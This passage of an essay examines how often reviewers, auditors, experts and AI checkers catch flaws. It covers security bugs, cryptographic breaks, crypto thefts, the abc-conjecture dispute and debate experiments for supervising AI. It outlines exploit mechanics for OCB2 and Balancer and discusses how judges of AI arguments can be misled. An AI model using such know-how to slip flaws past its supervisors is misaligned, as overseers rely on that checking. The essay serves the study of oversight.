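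Reviewers did better on files they had often reviewed before, but those with more reviews overall did slightly worse. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that finding security flaws takes skills that ordinary reviewing does not teach. Another possibility is that experienced reviewers get the hardest changes. The model controlled for file complexity, but that may not capture everything that makes a change hard to review.

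In *A security perspective on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) studied the Chromium browser and found 71 security flaws that reviewers had caught and 114 that they had missed, although the abstract reverses these totals. Mistakes typical of C++, such as using released memory, made up 29 percent of the missed flaws but only 11 percent of the caught ones. This surprised the researchers, who considered such mistakes highly localised and easy to check without reading much other code. Paul and colleagues attribute missed flaws of this kind to the larger context a reviewer needs. The fix may well be a single line even when a reviewer has to read a lot of code to see that it is needed.

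More than two reviewers took part in 39 of the 71 reviews that caught a flaw. Di Biase and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that additional reviewers help, but they give no corresponding figure for the reviews that missed a flaw. People may also call in a colleague because something already looks suspicious. In the model by Paul and colleagues, the number of reviewers made no significant difference.

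Reviewers' detection rate for security flaws can't be calculated from these counts. The number of caught flaws depends on the search terms, the number of missed ones depends on what people happened to report later, and flaws that nobody has found yet are in neither group. Dividing 516 by 890 gives 58 percent for Chromium OS, and the same calculation for the browser gives 38 percent. The Chromium OS figure becomes 68 percent if one counts the 239 escaped flaws instead of the 374 changes behind them.

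A case-control study can still compare kinds of flaws. In the table, the odds of catching an unreleased resource are 71 to 4 and the odds of catching a faulty input check are 9 to 72, a ratio of 142. If the search had found only half of the caught flaws of each kind, both odds would halve but their ratio would stay the same. The comparison is valid only if the search misses both kinds equally often, which is doubtful given its list of terms.

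Reviewers rarely comment on security, so a random sample of their comments would have to be very large to include many about it. Di Biase and colleagues read 1,155 randomly chosen comments and found 11 about security.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a missing input check in OpenSSL, an encryption library that protects connections to many websites. Chromium OS reviewers usually missed flaws of this kind. A version of OpenSSL released in March 2012 added "heartbeat" messages, which let one computer check that another is still connected. The sender supplies some bytes and states how many there are, and the receiver sends them back. The new code didn't check that the stated number matched the number of bytes received.

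An attacker could therefore send one byte, claim to have sent thousands, and receive thousands of bytes from the neighbouring memory, which might contain passwords or private keys. The published standard for heartbeat messages requires the receiver to discard a message whose stated length is too large. Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, also co-wrote that standard.

Another OpenSSL developer reviewed the change before accepting it at the end of 2011. He had the faulty lines in front of him but also did not recognise the flaw. Released versions of OpenSSL contained it for two years. The public learned of it in April 2014 from Neel Mehta, an engineer at Google, and the Finnish security company Codenomicon, who had found it independently.

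### Unnecessary parameters in Zcash

The cryptocurrency Zcash lets people prove that a payment is valid without revealing who is paying whom or how much. The proofs rely on public parameters calculated from secret numbers, and anyone who knew these numbers could forge a proof. As a precaution, the Zcash team removed the wireless chips from brand-new computers before calculating the parameters and destroyed the computers afterwards (Sophos, 2019).

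These precautions could not protect against a flaw in the published design. Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, showed that the design included unnecessary parameters that had to stay secret. With them, a forger could turn a valid proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of any other, and so create counterfeit money.

In simplified form, the program that checks a proof adds a public part, which describes the payment, to a private part supplied by the prover, and tests the total. Suppose a valid proof has a public part of 3 and a private part of 7. A forger who wants a public part of 8 can keep the total at 10 by changing the private part to 2. Another check is supposed to prevent this, because passing it with an altered private part requires values that nobody should have. The extra parameters let a forger bypass this check, according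 to the software vulnerability database OSV (2019).

Ordinary use would never have exposed this flaw, because every honest proof worked. Checking that the listed parameters were sufficient would not have exposed it either. To find it, a reader had to ask whether each parameter was necessary and what someone could do with an unnecessary one.

The design dated from 2014, and Zcash had used it since its launch in 2016. Parno (2015), in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, had described an earlier flaw in this line of work that affected several published systems. It is unclear whether he or anyone else had considered what the extra parameters were for.

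Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at Zcash, found the flaw on 1 March 2018. According to *The infinite inflation glitch*, a forum post on the case, he was preparing a presentation about how the team had generated the parameters. Having to explain them to an audience may have given him a reason, which ordinary readers lacked, to ask about each one. Fortune (2019) reports that only four insiders knew of the flaw at first, and that they put the fix in a planned upgrade that October without telling anyone else.

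### A missing link in Zcash's newer code

Zcash had another counterfeiting flaw from May 2022 to June 2026, in a newer part of the system called Orchard. This time the design was sound but the code left out a condition. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2026), the developers' account, locates the flaw in a calculation that multiplies a point on a curve by a number.

To use ordinary numbers in place of the points, suppose a proof has to show that someone multiplied B by 13. A loop of many small steps handles 8 of the 13, and separate steps handle the other 5. If B is 2, the result should be 8 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 26. Each step in the loop has its own copy of B. The code checked that these copies matched each other, but not that they matched B. A cheat could therefore use 7 throughout the loop and get 8 × 7 + 5 × 2 = 66, and the program would accept it.

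*Audits and Historical Issues*, an unofficial guide to the code, lists four audits from 2021 and 2022. Two of them, by Trail of Bits and NCC Group, covered the package in which the flaw later turned up. According to the guide, the findings repeatedly concerned the risk in this type of arithmetic that a shortcut formula for adding points fails for certain inputs. The auditors may therefore have examined the right code but checked it for a different problem. The guide does not say whether anyone traced the copies of B, or whether the versions the auditors read already lacked the link.

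Audit reports seldom show which steps nobody examined, because they list problems and not the steps that someone checked and found sound. For example, NCC Group's *Zcash NU5 Review*, which covers the upgrade that introduced Orchard, reports a fault in how the code picks random points and adds remarks, mostly about unused code, duplicated code and unclear documentation. A supervisor who wanted to know which steps had been missed would have to ask for a report that also lists the steps found sound.

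QuillAudits, a company that sells audits, argues that every part of the calculation will look correct to someone who reads the code in order. To notice the missing link, the reader has to trace which values the program ties together across the whole calculation, which the company says is more than people can reliably keep in their heads. But it also says more than 80 percent of findings in published audits of such code are of this general kind, which suggests auditors do find many of them.

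Taylor Hornby, a security engineer who had previously worked on Zcash, found the flaw on 29 May 2026. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that a company supporting Zcash had hired him the month before to look for flaws. He used Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model released the previous day, in a review aimed at Orchard's proofs. One success isn't enough to tell how much was due to the model and how much to Hornby's knowledge of where to point it.

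Nobody can tell from the cryptographic records whether someone exploited the flaw earlier. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, partly because the flaw had escaped leading cryptographers for years and few people could have found it. Counts of exploited flaws might miss undetectable counterfeiting, because nobody finds money missing from an account and complains.

### A security proof that stood for fourteen years

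OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages so that the recipient can also detect tampering. It dates from 2004, came with a mathematical proof of security, and became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* by Inoue and Minematsu showed how to forge a message after seeing one suitable encrypted message. They write that researchers had studied OCB2 extensively and widely believed it secure because of the proofs.

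The flaw can be seen in messages of one and two blocks. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, an operation on binary numbers in which combining anything with itself gives zero. E is an ordinary cipher with a secret key, L is a secret value that depends on the message number, and n is a known constant, the length of a block. OCB2 encrypts the two blocks M₁ and M₂ as follows:

- C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁)
- C₂ = M₂ ⊕ P, where P = E(4L ⊕ n)

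For a message with a single block M, it calculates:

- C = M ⊕ Q, where Q = E(2L ⊕ n)
- tag = E(6L ⊕ M)

The recipient uses the tag to detect tampering. Both versions use 2L, but only the two-block version hides the output of E behind another 2L. An attacker can exploit this in three steps.

1. The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is n and whose second block is known. Now C₁ equals 2L ⊕ Q, and the attacker can calculate P as M₂ ⊕ C₂.
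2. The attacker sends C₁ ⊕ n as a one-block message with the same message number. The recipient combines it with Q and gets M = 2L ⊕ n.
3. The recipient expects the tag E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ n). Since 6L ⊕ 2L is 4L, this equals E(4L ⊕ n), which is P. The attacker already knows P and sends it as the tag.

The attack on OCB2 makes the recipient accept a message that nobody with the key wrote. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) explains that the building block inside OCB2 is secure only under certain restrictions, which OCB2 does not always respect. The mistake in OCB2's security proof was therefore much like the misused citations that Granville describes in mathematics, where an author applies a correct theorem to a case it does not cover. Checking the theorem about the building block would not have exposed the mistake, because the theorem is sound, but a proof assistant would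 not have accepted its use in OCB2 without a proof that the restrictions held.

It is unclear whether any earlier reader had compared the restrictions with the way OCB2 used the block. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein called the story "terrifying" in a November 2018 post, although he thought OCB2's successor, OCB3, seemed safe.

Once Inoue and Minematsu had shown where the weakness was, others quickly extended the attack. The two had not seen at first how serious the flaw was, and they wrote in their original paper that the attacks did not break the privacy of messages. By mid-November, Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, had used their work and a further attack by Bertram Poettering to recover the contents of encrypted messages.

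### A rounding error that an auditor had reported

In November 2025 attackers stole about $128 million from Balancer, a system of programs for exchanging cryptocurrencies, according to an estimate cited in Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025). Several companies had audited Balancer, and three of them published accounts of what they had and had not checked. Each had a reputation to protect, but the accounts give specific dates and are largely consistent with one another.

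Balancer keeps tokens in shared pools. When a user requests an amount of one token, the program calculates how much of another the user has to pay. As part of this calculation, it multiplies the requested amount by an exchange rate and drops any fraction. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit company OpenZeppelin, describe a case from the attack in which the requested amount was 17 of the token's smallest units and the rate was about 1.058. The product is about 17.99, but the program cut it to 17, so it set the price as if the user were taking about 5.5 percent less.

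The loss is negligible for ordinary amounts because one whole token typically contains a billion billion of these units. The attackers therefore drained a pool until it held very little, took 17 of the last 18 units of a token at the reduced price, restored the balance and repeated the process. Balancer settled accounts only at the end of such a series, so they didn't need to own the tokens they used to drain the pool.

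Balancer's developers knew about the rounding and wrote in a comment beside the line that they expected its effect to be minimal, with no error unless someone replaced a certain function. Starting in July 2021, they replaced that function in several new kinds of pool with a version that included exchange rates. One kind, added that September, later became the main target of the theft.

OpenZeppelin audited Balancer twice in 2021, but neither audit covered the new pools. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes three audits in 2021. In April, the flaw that attackers later used was not yet in the code, but the auditors found similar rounding problems and wrote guidance on handling them. In October, they examined another of the new kinds of pool and reported the flaw. They could not establish whether it was exploitable there, so they marked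 it "undetermined severity" and recommended more testing.

In September 2022 Trail of Bits audited the type of pool that attackers later robbed, but the agreement excluded the library that did the pool's mathematics. The company had located the flaw four years before the theft but had not established what effect it could have. The effect depended on how little a pool might hold and on what happened over a long series of exchanges, neither of which was visible in the faulty line of code.

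The audit company Certora also examined these pools in 2022, by hand and with a program that proves properties of code. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), it proved that users' shares in a pool never add up to more than the official total, and that nobody can create new shares without adding assets. The theft was possible even though both properties held. Certora now says it should also have tried to prove that nobody can gain by exchanging a token and then exchanging it back. It had also simplified the pools' mathematics to make the proofs manageable, and such simplification can hide small rounding errors.

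### The auditors' reply

Brener and colleagues object to the conclusion that audits are useless. They write that four companies audited this version of Balancer, each with a different assignment, and that auditors doing isolated reviews lose track of a program as it changes. They recommend a continuing relationship with one auditor, which OpenZeppelin also sells as a service. The company says it has found more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws before release. That is good evidence that audits prevent thefts, but without the number of flaws its auditors missed, it is little help in estimating how likely they are to find a particular one.

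Limited audit scopes and later changes explain part of what happened at Balancer. OpenZeppelin could not have found a flaw in pools it had not agreed to examine, and Trail of Bits had to leave out the mathematics in 2022. But these limits and changes don't explain why the October 2021 finding led to no repair, or why Certora proved properties that were too weak. Users who put money into a pool rely on all of the code, whichever files each auditor excluded, and several audits with different scopes may leave most files read only once and some not at all.

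Trail of Bits adds that few people in the industry regarded rounding as a serious danger in 2021. The largest thefts of that period involved stolen keys and similar failures. The company would now rate the arithmetic of code without a full plan for rounding as "weak" instead of "moderate". In the holiday experiment, too, reviewers did much better on the flaw with a well-known attack.

Sometimes the flaw is in how a system is set up, not in any line of its code. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) describes a theft in April 2026 in which the program that released the money worked as its designers intended. The program relied on a single outside party to confirm that messages were genuine, and the attacker had taken control of that party. An auditor who read every line correctly could still have approved the program. Finding the flaw required looking at how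 the owners had set up the whole system.

### What would give a detection rate

Audit contests give a better estimate of how often experts find a flaw than individual post-mortems do. On platforms such as Code4rena and Sherlock, many auditors examine the same code during the same period, and those who report the same flaw share the reward. The results show how many people found each flaw. If only one of 50 auditors finds a serious flaw, the success rate for that flaw is 2 percent among those who entered.

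The share of audit contest entrants who find a given flaw can understate auditors' ability, because some entrants may read only part of the code or give up early. A useful study would record who opened the file containing the flaw and for how long. The rate also covers only flaws that somebody found, although the overlap between auditors' findings can help estimate how many were missed.

Counting thefts from audited programs can mislead in the other direction, making audits seem useless when most programs have had one. Suppose 90 out of 100 programs had passed an audit, and thieves robbed one of these 90 and one of the other 10. Half of the robbed programs would have passed an audit, but the unaudited programs would have been robbed at nine times the rate. Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of the audit, since owners who pay for one may be more careful in general, and thieves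 prefer programs that hold a lot of money.

### Flaws planted by insiders

All the flaws above were apparently honest mistakes, but insiders have also got deliberate flaws past other people's checks. In 2024 a maintainer of xz Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems, released versions containing a backdoor. Several Linux distributions accepted them into their test versions. About five weeks after the first of these releases, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking roughly half a second longer than usual. He was not looking for an attack, but he traced the delay to xz.

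## Judging a step after someone has pointed to it

A supervisor who has been shown a suspect step still has to decide whether it is sound, which can be hard even for experts. In one famous dispute in number theory, both sides have known since 2018 which step is at issue, and they still disagree about whether it is valid. Debate is designed on the assumption that judging the step is the easy part, because the step is small.

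### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Let a and b be positive whole numbers with no common factor, let c be their sum, and let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually c is smaller than r. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so r is 330. But for 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are only 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30 and c is much larger. The abc conjecture is that for any exponent above 1, however close to 1, only finitely many such sums have a c greater than r raised to that exponent.

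In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture, in four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two number theorists from Germany, spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto in March 2018. They then wrote that the proof fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The abc conjecture follows from that corollary, according to nLab's *Mochizuki's corollary 3.12*, which supports Scholze and Stix. The journal of Mochizuki's institute still published the papers in 2021.

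Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, illustrates the main idea with ordinary numbers. He takes two copies of the same number system and links them so that each number in one copy corresponds to its Nth power in the other. Taking the Nth power multiplies a number's size, measured by its logarithm, by N. He then claims that he can describe both copies in a common setting, where the two sizes agree up to a small error E. If the original size is h, this gives

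N·h ≤ h + E, and therefore h ≤ E/(N − 1)

With N = 10 and E = 18, for example, h can be at most 2. In the real argument, h measures the complexity of an elliptic curve, and a limit of this kind leads to the abc conjecture.

Scholze and Stix objected, in simplified terms, that each copy has its own scale. One unit in the first copy corresponds to N units in the second, much as one yard corresponds to three feet. Converting the units consistently shows only that N·h equals N·h. Without the conversion, the two sides agree only if we allow an error of about (N − 1)·h, which reduces the inequality to h ≤ h.

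Mochizuki replies that they treated the two copies as one and so removed the part that the argument depends on. Raising numbers to a power preserves multiplication but not addition. Squaring every number in 2 × 3 = 6 gives 4 × 9 = 36, which is true, but squaring every number in 1 + 2 = 3 gives 1 + 4 = 9, which is false. The two copies therefore share their multiplication but not their addition, and he says the common setting works only if they stay distinct. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), he calls critics who consider the extra copies unnecessary the "redundant copies school".

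Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, takes a third position, arguing that many distinct versions of arithmetic exist but that the theorem Mochizuki relies on gives no effective way to exhibit them. Joshi offers his own theory to fill that gap.

### Why pointing to the corollary did not settle it

A judge who goes straight to Corollary 3.12 has to decide whether the error E is small. That depends on how Mochizuki constructs the common setting in Theorem 3.11 of the same paper, *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory III* (2018). The paper works with a two-dimensional diagram of objects that he defined in the first paper of the series. His plan for formalising the theory also lists 17 papers from 1995 to 2015 whose results are to be covered. A reader may need several hundred pages to judge this step, compared with one earlier line for the flawed step in the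 false proof that two equals one.

Scholze and Stix avoided this problem by replacing the theory with a simpler version in which they could judge the step. Mathematicians routinely do this, but Mochizuki says the simpler version is a different argument. Outsiders then have to judge whether the simplification was faithful, which again requires the full theory. The result is a deadlock. Mochizuki himself says that people will not study the papers without a clear summary that gives them confidence in the proof, but that they can properly understand its logic only by studying the papers.

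A neutral team has tried to break the deadlock with Lean. In March 2026, ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) disclosed a project that had been running in earnest since September 2024. Its five core members include Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led the Lean project that verified a theorem of Scholze's. Topaz said the team kept arriving at one specific point in the theory, which they could now state precisely enough to formalise but could not get past. They did not know whether this was due to a gap in the proof or to the limits of their own understanding.

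Hoshi, whose task was to explain the theory to the others, said many of them still felt "some insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, the same place Scholze and Stix had named. Another member, Kiran Kedlaya, thinks the contradiction Scholze and Stix reported came from a miscommunication, and considers the proof's status unresolved. The team planned an interim report for 17 July. In August, Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* still described the claimed proof as dividing the field.

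Mochizuki has also written Lean code with colleagues. In April 2026 he described it as skeletal and not yet suitable for release. It covers only the final part of the disputed argument, from a reworked version of Theorem 3.11 to the corollary. Even a complete version would show only that the corollary follows from the reworked theorem, so critics could object to the proof of that theorem instead. Mochizuki more or less expects this, as he writes that the current stage will show that the proof of Theorem 3.11 is what really matters.

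Formalisation is much easier when experts already agree on what each step means. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem follows a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Mochizuki's argument has no comparable exposition that both sides accept.

The abc dispute is an extreme case because few disputed steps depend on so much unfamiliar theory. But it shows that a step can be short on the page and still too large to judge. If two AI systems debated this proof, they might reach Corollary 3.12 within a few rounds, and the judge would still be unable to rule. The systems would have to keep splitting the corollary into smaller claims that both sides accepted as faithful to the original, which is roughly what the Lean team spent a year and a half attempting.

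### Experts ruling on flagged errors

Most errors take far less background to judge. In several recent studies, experts judged errors that an AI system had reported or planted. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and invalid derivations. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals.

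In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine-learning papers and had AI models insert one flaw into the design of each. People with graduate training in the field then judged whether each flaw was real. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models write new proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Two experts reviewed the proofs that an AI checker had marked as wrong.

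| Study | What the experts judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers | 263 upheld (83%) |
| Kim and colleagues | 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers | Composite score of 60% for the best AI reviewer and 48% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer |
| Ebadian and colleagues | 210 planted flaws | 166 upheld (79%) |
| Li and colleagues | 29 proofs marked as wrong | 26 still counted as wrong after review (90%) |

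The scores in the second row are not directly comparable with the others, because they combine correctness with whether a criticism was significant and well supported. The AI reviewers could also make at most five criticisms per paper, so they could choose their strongest, while the human reviews contained nearly nine on average. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant.

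These percentages measure how often the AI was right, assuming the experts were. Measuring the experts' own accuracy would require at least a second opinion on the same items, and preferably items whose correct answers were already known. In *Tampered ML*, only one person reviewed each flaw, so there is no rate of agreement. The judges in *To Err Is Human* were the study's own authors, and the 83 percent does not show how often two of them would have agreed about the same mistake.

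The averages in the study of *Nature* papers don't show this either. For whole papers, Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But committees may disagree about a paper's importance even when they agree on every error in it.

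In Bianchi and colleagues' study, the human judge and the AI checker each marked which of the 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive, meaning that they might change a result or mislead a typical reader. They agreed on 62 of the 100 mistakes that at least one of them marked. It is therefore easier to agree that a line is wrong than to agree on whether the mistake matters.

When the validators in *Tampered ML* did not uphold a planted flaw, they usually agreed that the design had changed but not that it had clearly become worse. Some saw the new version as a legitimate alternative, or thought the answer depended on details the text left out. Weber's mathematicians all noticed "the gap" and then disagreed about it in much the same way.

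Validators also upheld fewer of the planted flaws that were hard for AI models. They upheld 93 percent in designs that three strong models had all gotten right, but 66 percent in designs that all three had gotten wrong. Perhaps the models failed because many of these flaws were not real, or the flaws were real and the validators missed them too. With only one opinion per item, we can't tell these explanations apart. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, and after correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86 percent of the flaws in the whole collection are valid.

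### Whether a wrong pointer misleads the judge

The *Tampered ML* procedure comes close to testing adjudication directly. Each validator first saw the original and the flawed design in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or marked the choice as unclear. The designs were typically about 1,050 words long and differed in about 2 percent of the text, so validators could see from the highlighting where the flaw was. Each validator then saw which design was the original, read a description of the intended flaw and gave a final ruling.

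The 79 percent comes from these final rulings. Ebadian and colleagues meant to check the quality of their collection, not to measure how well people do unaided. Comparing each validator's first choice with the final ruling would show how often an explanation changes someone's mind. If some explanations were deliberately false, the same comparison would show how often a convincing explanation misleads an expert.

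None of the four studies deliberately mixed in false reports. The judges in *To Err Is Human* rejected 53 of the 316 reports, so they did not accept everything the AI reported, but nobody knows how many of the 263 they upheld were false. The best evidence of how often people accept false claims is still the earlier experiment in which programmers accepted about half of the incorrect AI-written assertions about code. That is a poor result for people who were looking directly at each assertion. But they may have been less expert than the scientists in the four studies, and they had no opponent to argue against the assertions.

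How easily an expert can reject a false report probably depends on how much they must read or look up to judge it. One paper in *To Err Is Human* claimed that its method never gives two different graphs (networks of points and connections) the same description. According to the proof, graphs with equal descriptions must have the same end points. But the last stage of the method used only an unordered collection of values, so equal descriptions show only that the values match, not the points. A reader can judge this from a few lines. Another paper gave the size of a standard dataset as 30 million pairs, when it was about 0.3 million. Nothing in that sentence looks wrong, so a judge has to know the dataset or look it up.

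The 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. Annotators for *Hard2Verify* needed about the same time for one step of an olympiad solution.

### Scans that outrun the experts

AI systems can now report errors much faster than experts can judge them. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers, and it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes in each, nearly 12,000 in total. People examined 316 of them, less than 3 percent. Those 316 came from papers in which the checker had reported at least one substantive mistake, so the share of reports that people would uphold may be different in other papers.

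*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) describes an automated scan of more than 37,000 mathematics papers. The scan reported errors in 11.4 percent of papers on dynamical systems and 9.6 percent of those on numerical analysis. The abstract does not give the number of reports that mathematicians checked or confirmed, so the true error rates may differ. If the system wrongly flagged one in ten correct papers, it would report errors in about 10 percent of papers even if all of them were correct.

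The scan also reported errors in seven works by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. He worked before mathematicians had precise definitions of limits and convergence, so some of these reports may reflect a change in standards. An expert would have to decide whether to judge each step by the standards of Euler's time.

Some reports from such scans hold up. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are proving good at finding errors in decades-old papers and reference databases. But a count of confirmed errors can't show how many the agents missed. In the Euclid study, the two experts reviewed every proof the AI checker had marked as wrong and a sample of those that took a different route from Euclid's. They did not review the nearly 1,000 proofs the checker had classified as following the traditional argument, so any errors in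 those were not counted.

### How well AI checkers find the step

For a checker that names specific errors, recall is the share of real errors it finds, and precision is the share of its objections that are right. The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* had a precision of 83 percent on published papers and a recall of 60 percent on 90 errors the researchers had planted.

For research mathematics, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had an AI model rewrite each proof as short modules that state in ordinary language what they assume, what they conclude and why. The model then checks the modules one at a time. In one olympiad solution, an early proposition shows that a certain set cannot contain both a nonzero number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign.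 That does not follow, because 1 and −2 have different signs but are not negatives of each other. The mistake is easy to see once a module puts the two statements side by side.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 proofs from the second batch of First Proof, in which human referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 checking each proof once, the method had a recall of 66 percent and a precision of 77 percent, which means it found about 16 of the errors and raised about five false alarms. When the same model read each proof as a whole, it had a recall of 54 percent and a precision of 76 percent. A reviewer would have to read about 1.3 of the new method's objections for each real error, compared with 18 for the hypothetical checker described earlier.

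These proofs were easier than a random selection, because the researchers kept only those on which the referees had agreed. This rule tends to exclude steps like the one in the matroid proof, where experts found the gap but argued about its importance. The researchers also used an AI model to judge whether each objection matched a referee's, so the figures depend partly on that model's judgement.

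Whole papers were much harder. The researchers collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, missed about 40 percent of these errors even after eight runs, and raised several other objections per paper. Some of those objections may have been right, since the authors had disclosed only the errors they knew about.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check individual steps of ordinary written proofs. The system also checks that each Lean statement matches the written step, since a Lean proof can be valid even when the written step is wrong. On 200 university-level problems, it identified the exact first wrong step or accepted a valid proof 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the same model without this help.

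A stricter checker finds more flaws but also rejects more sound proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged, 10 of them flawed. An AI model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. A version that had to write out the justification for every step caught all ten, but it failed to verify three of the eleven sound proofs. One of those three relied on a convention among specialists that a certain kind of group consists of matrices, which the checker neither recognized nor assumed. A human judge from another field might have made the same mistake.

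AI checkers can also find the right step and then misjudge it. In *Tampered ML*, models had to choose the sounder of two designs, and they got credit only if they chose correctly whichever design came first. Claude Opus 5 did so 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When models chose the flawed design, they had often noticed the planted flaw but dismissed it as standard practice or accepted the excuse the proposal gave for it. Telling them that one design was flawed improved their results, as a similar warning did for developers reviewing code.

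The models did worse without a sound version for comparison. When designs were scored one at a time, Opus 5 gave the original a higher score than the flawed version in 68.8 percent of pairs, against 50 percent by chance. Supervisors usually have no sound version either, because an AI system presents only one argument. Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests, so the figures probably understate what the best checkers can do today.

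### Non-experts shown passages and arguments

If experts are scarce, a supervisor might show non-experts only the relevant part of a text and ask them to judge a disputed point. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 194 online workers. The workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story, which was typically about 5,000 words long. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw short passages that writers had selected to support each answer, and in a third they saw the writers' arguments as well.

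Workers were most accurate when they saw the passages without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the story. The passages worked as pointers, because clicking one took the worker to its place in the story. Half the passages came from writers who were assigned to defend the wrong answer and earned a bonus when a worker believed them. Workers still did better with this mix than with no passages, but they were never shown only the misleading ones.

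A few sentences of a story can often settle a question about it, so selected passages are more useful in this task than they would be for a long proof. A page from the third of Mochizuki's papers would not help a judge who had not read the first two. The arguments may also have failed because the writers worked separately and neither responded to the other. Later experiments could fix this, and Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns.

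Debates with several turns have done better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about similar stories in front of judges who could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. The judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer in half of the cases. Both arrangements included quoted passages, so having an opponent seems to have helped. When Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

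In the 2025 paper *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed facts rather than stories, asking people to judge claims about COVID-19. Those who read a debate between two AI systems were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those who consulted a single AI adviser. The benefit was about 15 points for people whose beliefs were already close to the scientific mainstream and about 5 points for sceptics. Judges' prior beliefs therefore still affect their rulings, even when they see both sides' evidence.

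The judges in these experiments chose between two answers, so a correct choice doesn't show that they understood the decisive passage. The experiments did not use obfuscated arguments, in which the honest side has no decisive passage to quote. The two 2026 tests of debate training described earlier used AI judges, so they add no evidence about human judges.

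## How more checkers, more time and greater length change the odds

In the trials at medical journals, reviewers found at most about a third of the planted major errors. One such reviewer offers little protection against a single flaw, but a supervisor can hire several. If each of n checkers finds a flaw with probability p, and their results are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

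(1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a checker finds the flaw, is one third, one checker misses it 67 percent of the time, five all miss it 13 percent of the time, and ten all miss it 2 percent. On this arithmetic, a supervisor could make up for mediocre checkers by hiring enough of them.

Real groups do worse because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and each checker has an 80 percent chance of finding an easy flaw and a 10 percent chance of finding a hard one. Each checker's average chance of finding a flaw is then 45 percent. The table compares this case with one in which each checker has a 45 percent chance of finding any flaw.

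| Checkers | Found, if every flaw is at 45% | Found, if half are at 80% and half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 70% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 83% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 94% |

The checkers in the last column work separately, but they tend to miss the same flaws because some flaws are harder to find than others. When the first checker misses a flaw, the chance that it is a hard one rises from 50 to 82 percent, so the second checker finds it only 23 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of finding the flaw therefore requires 22 checkers instead of about five.

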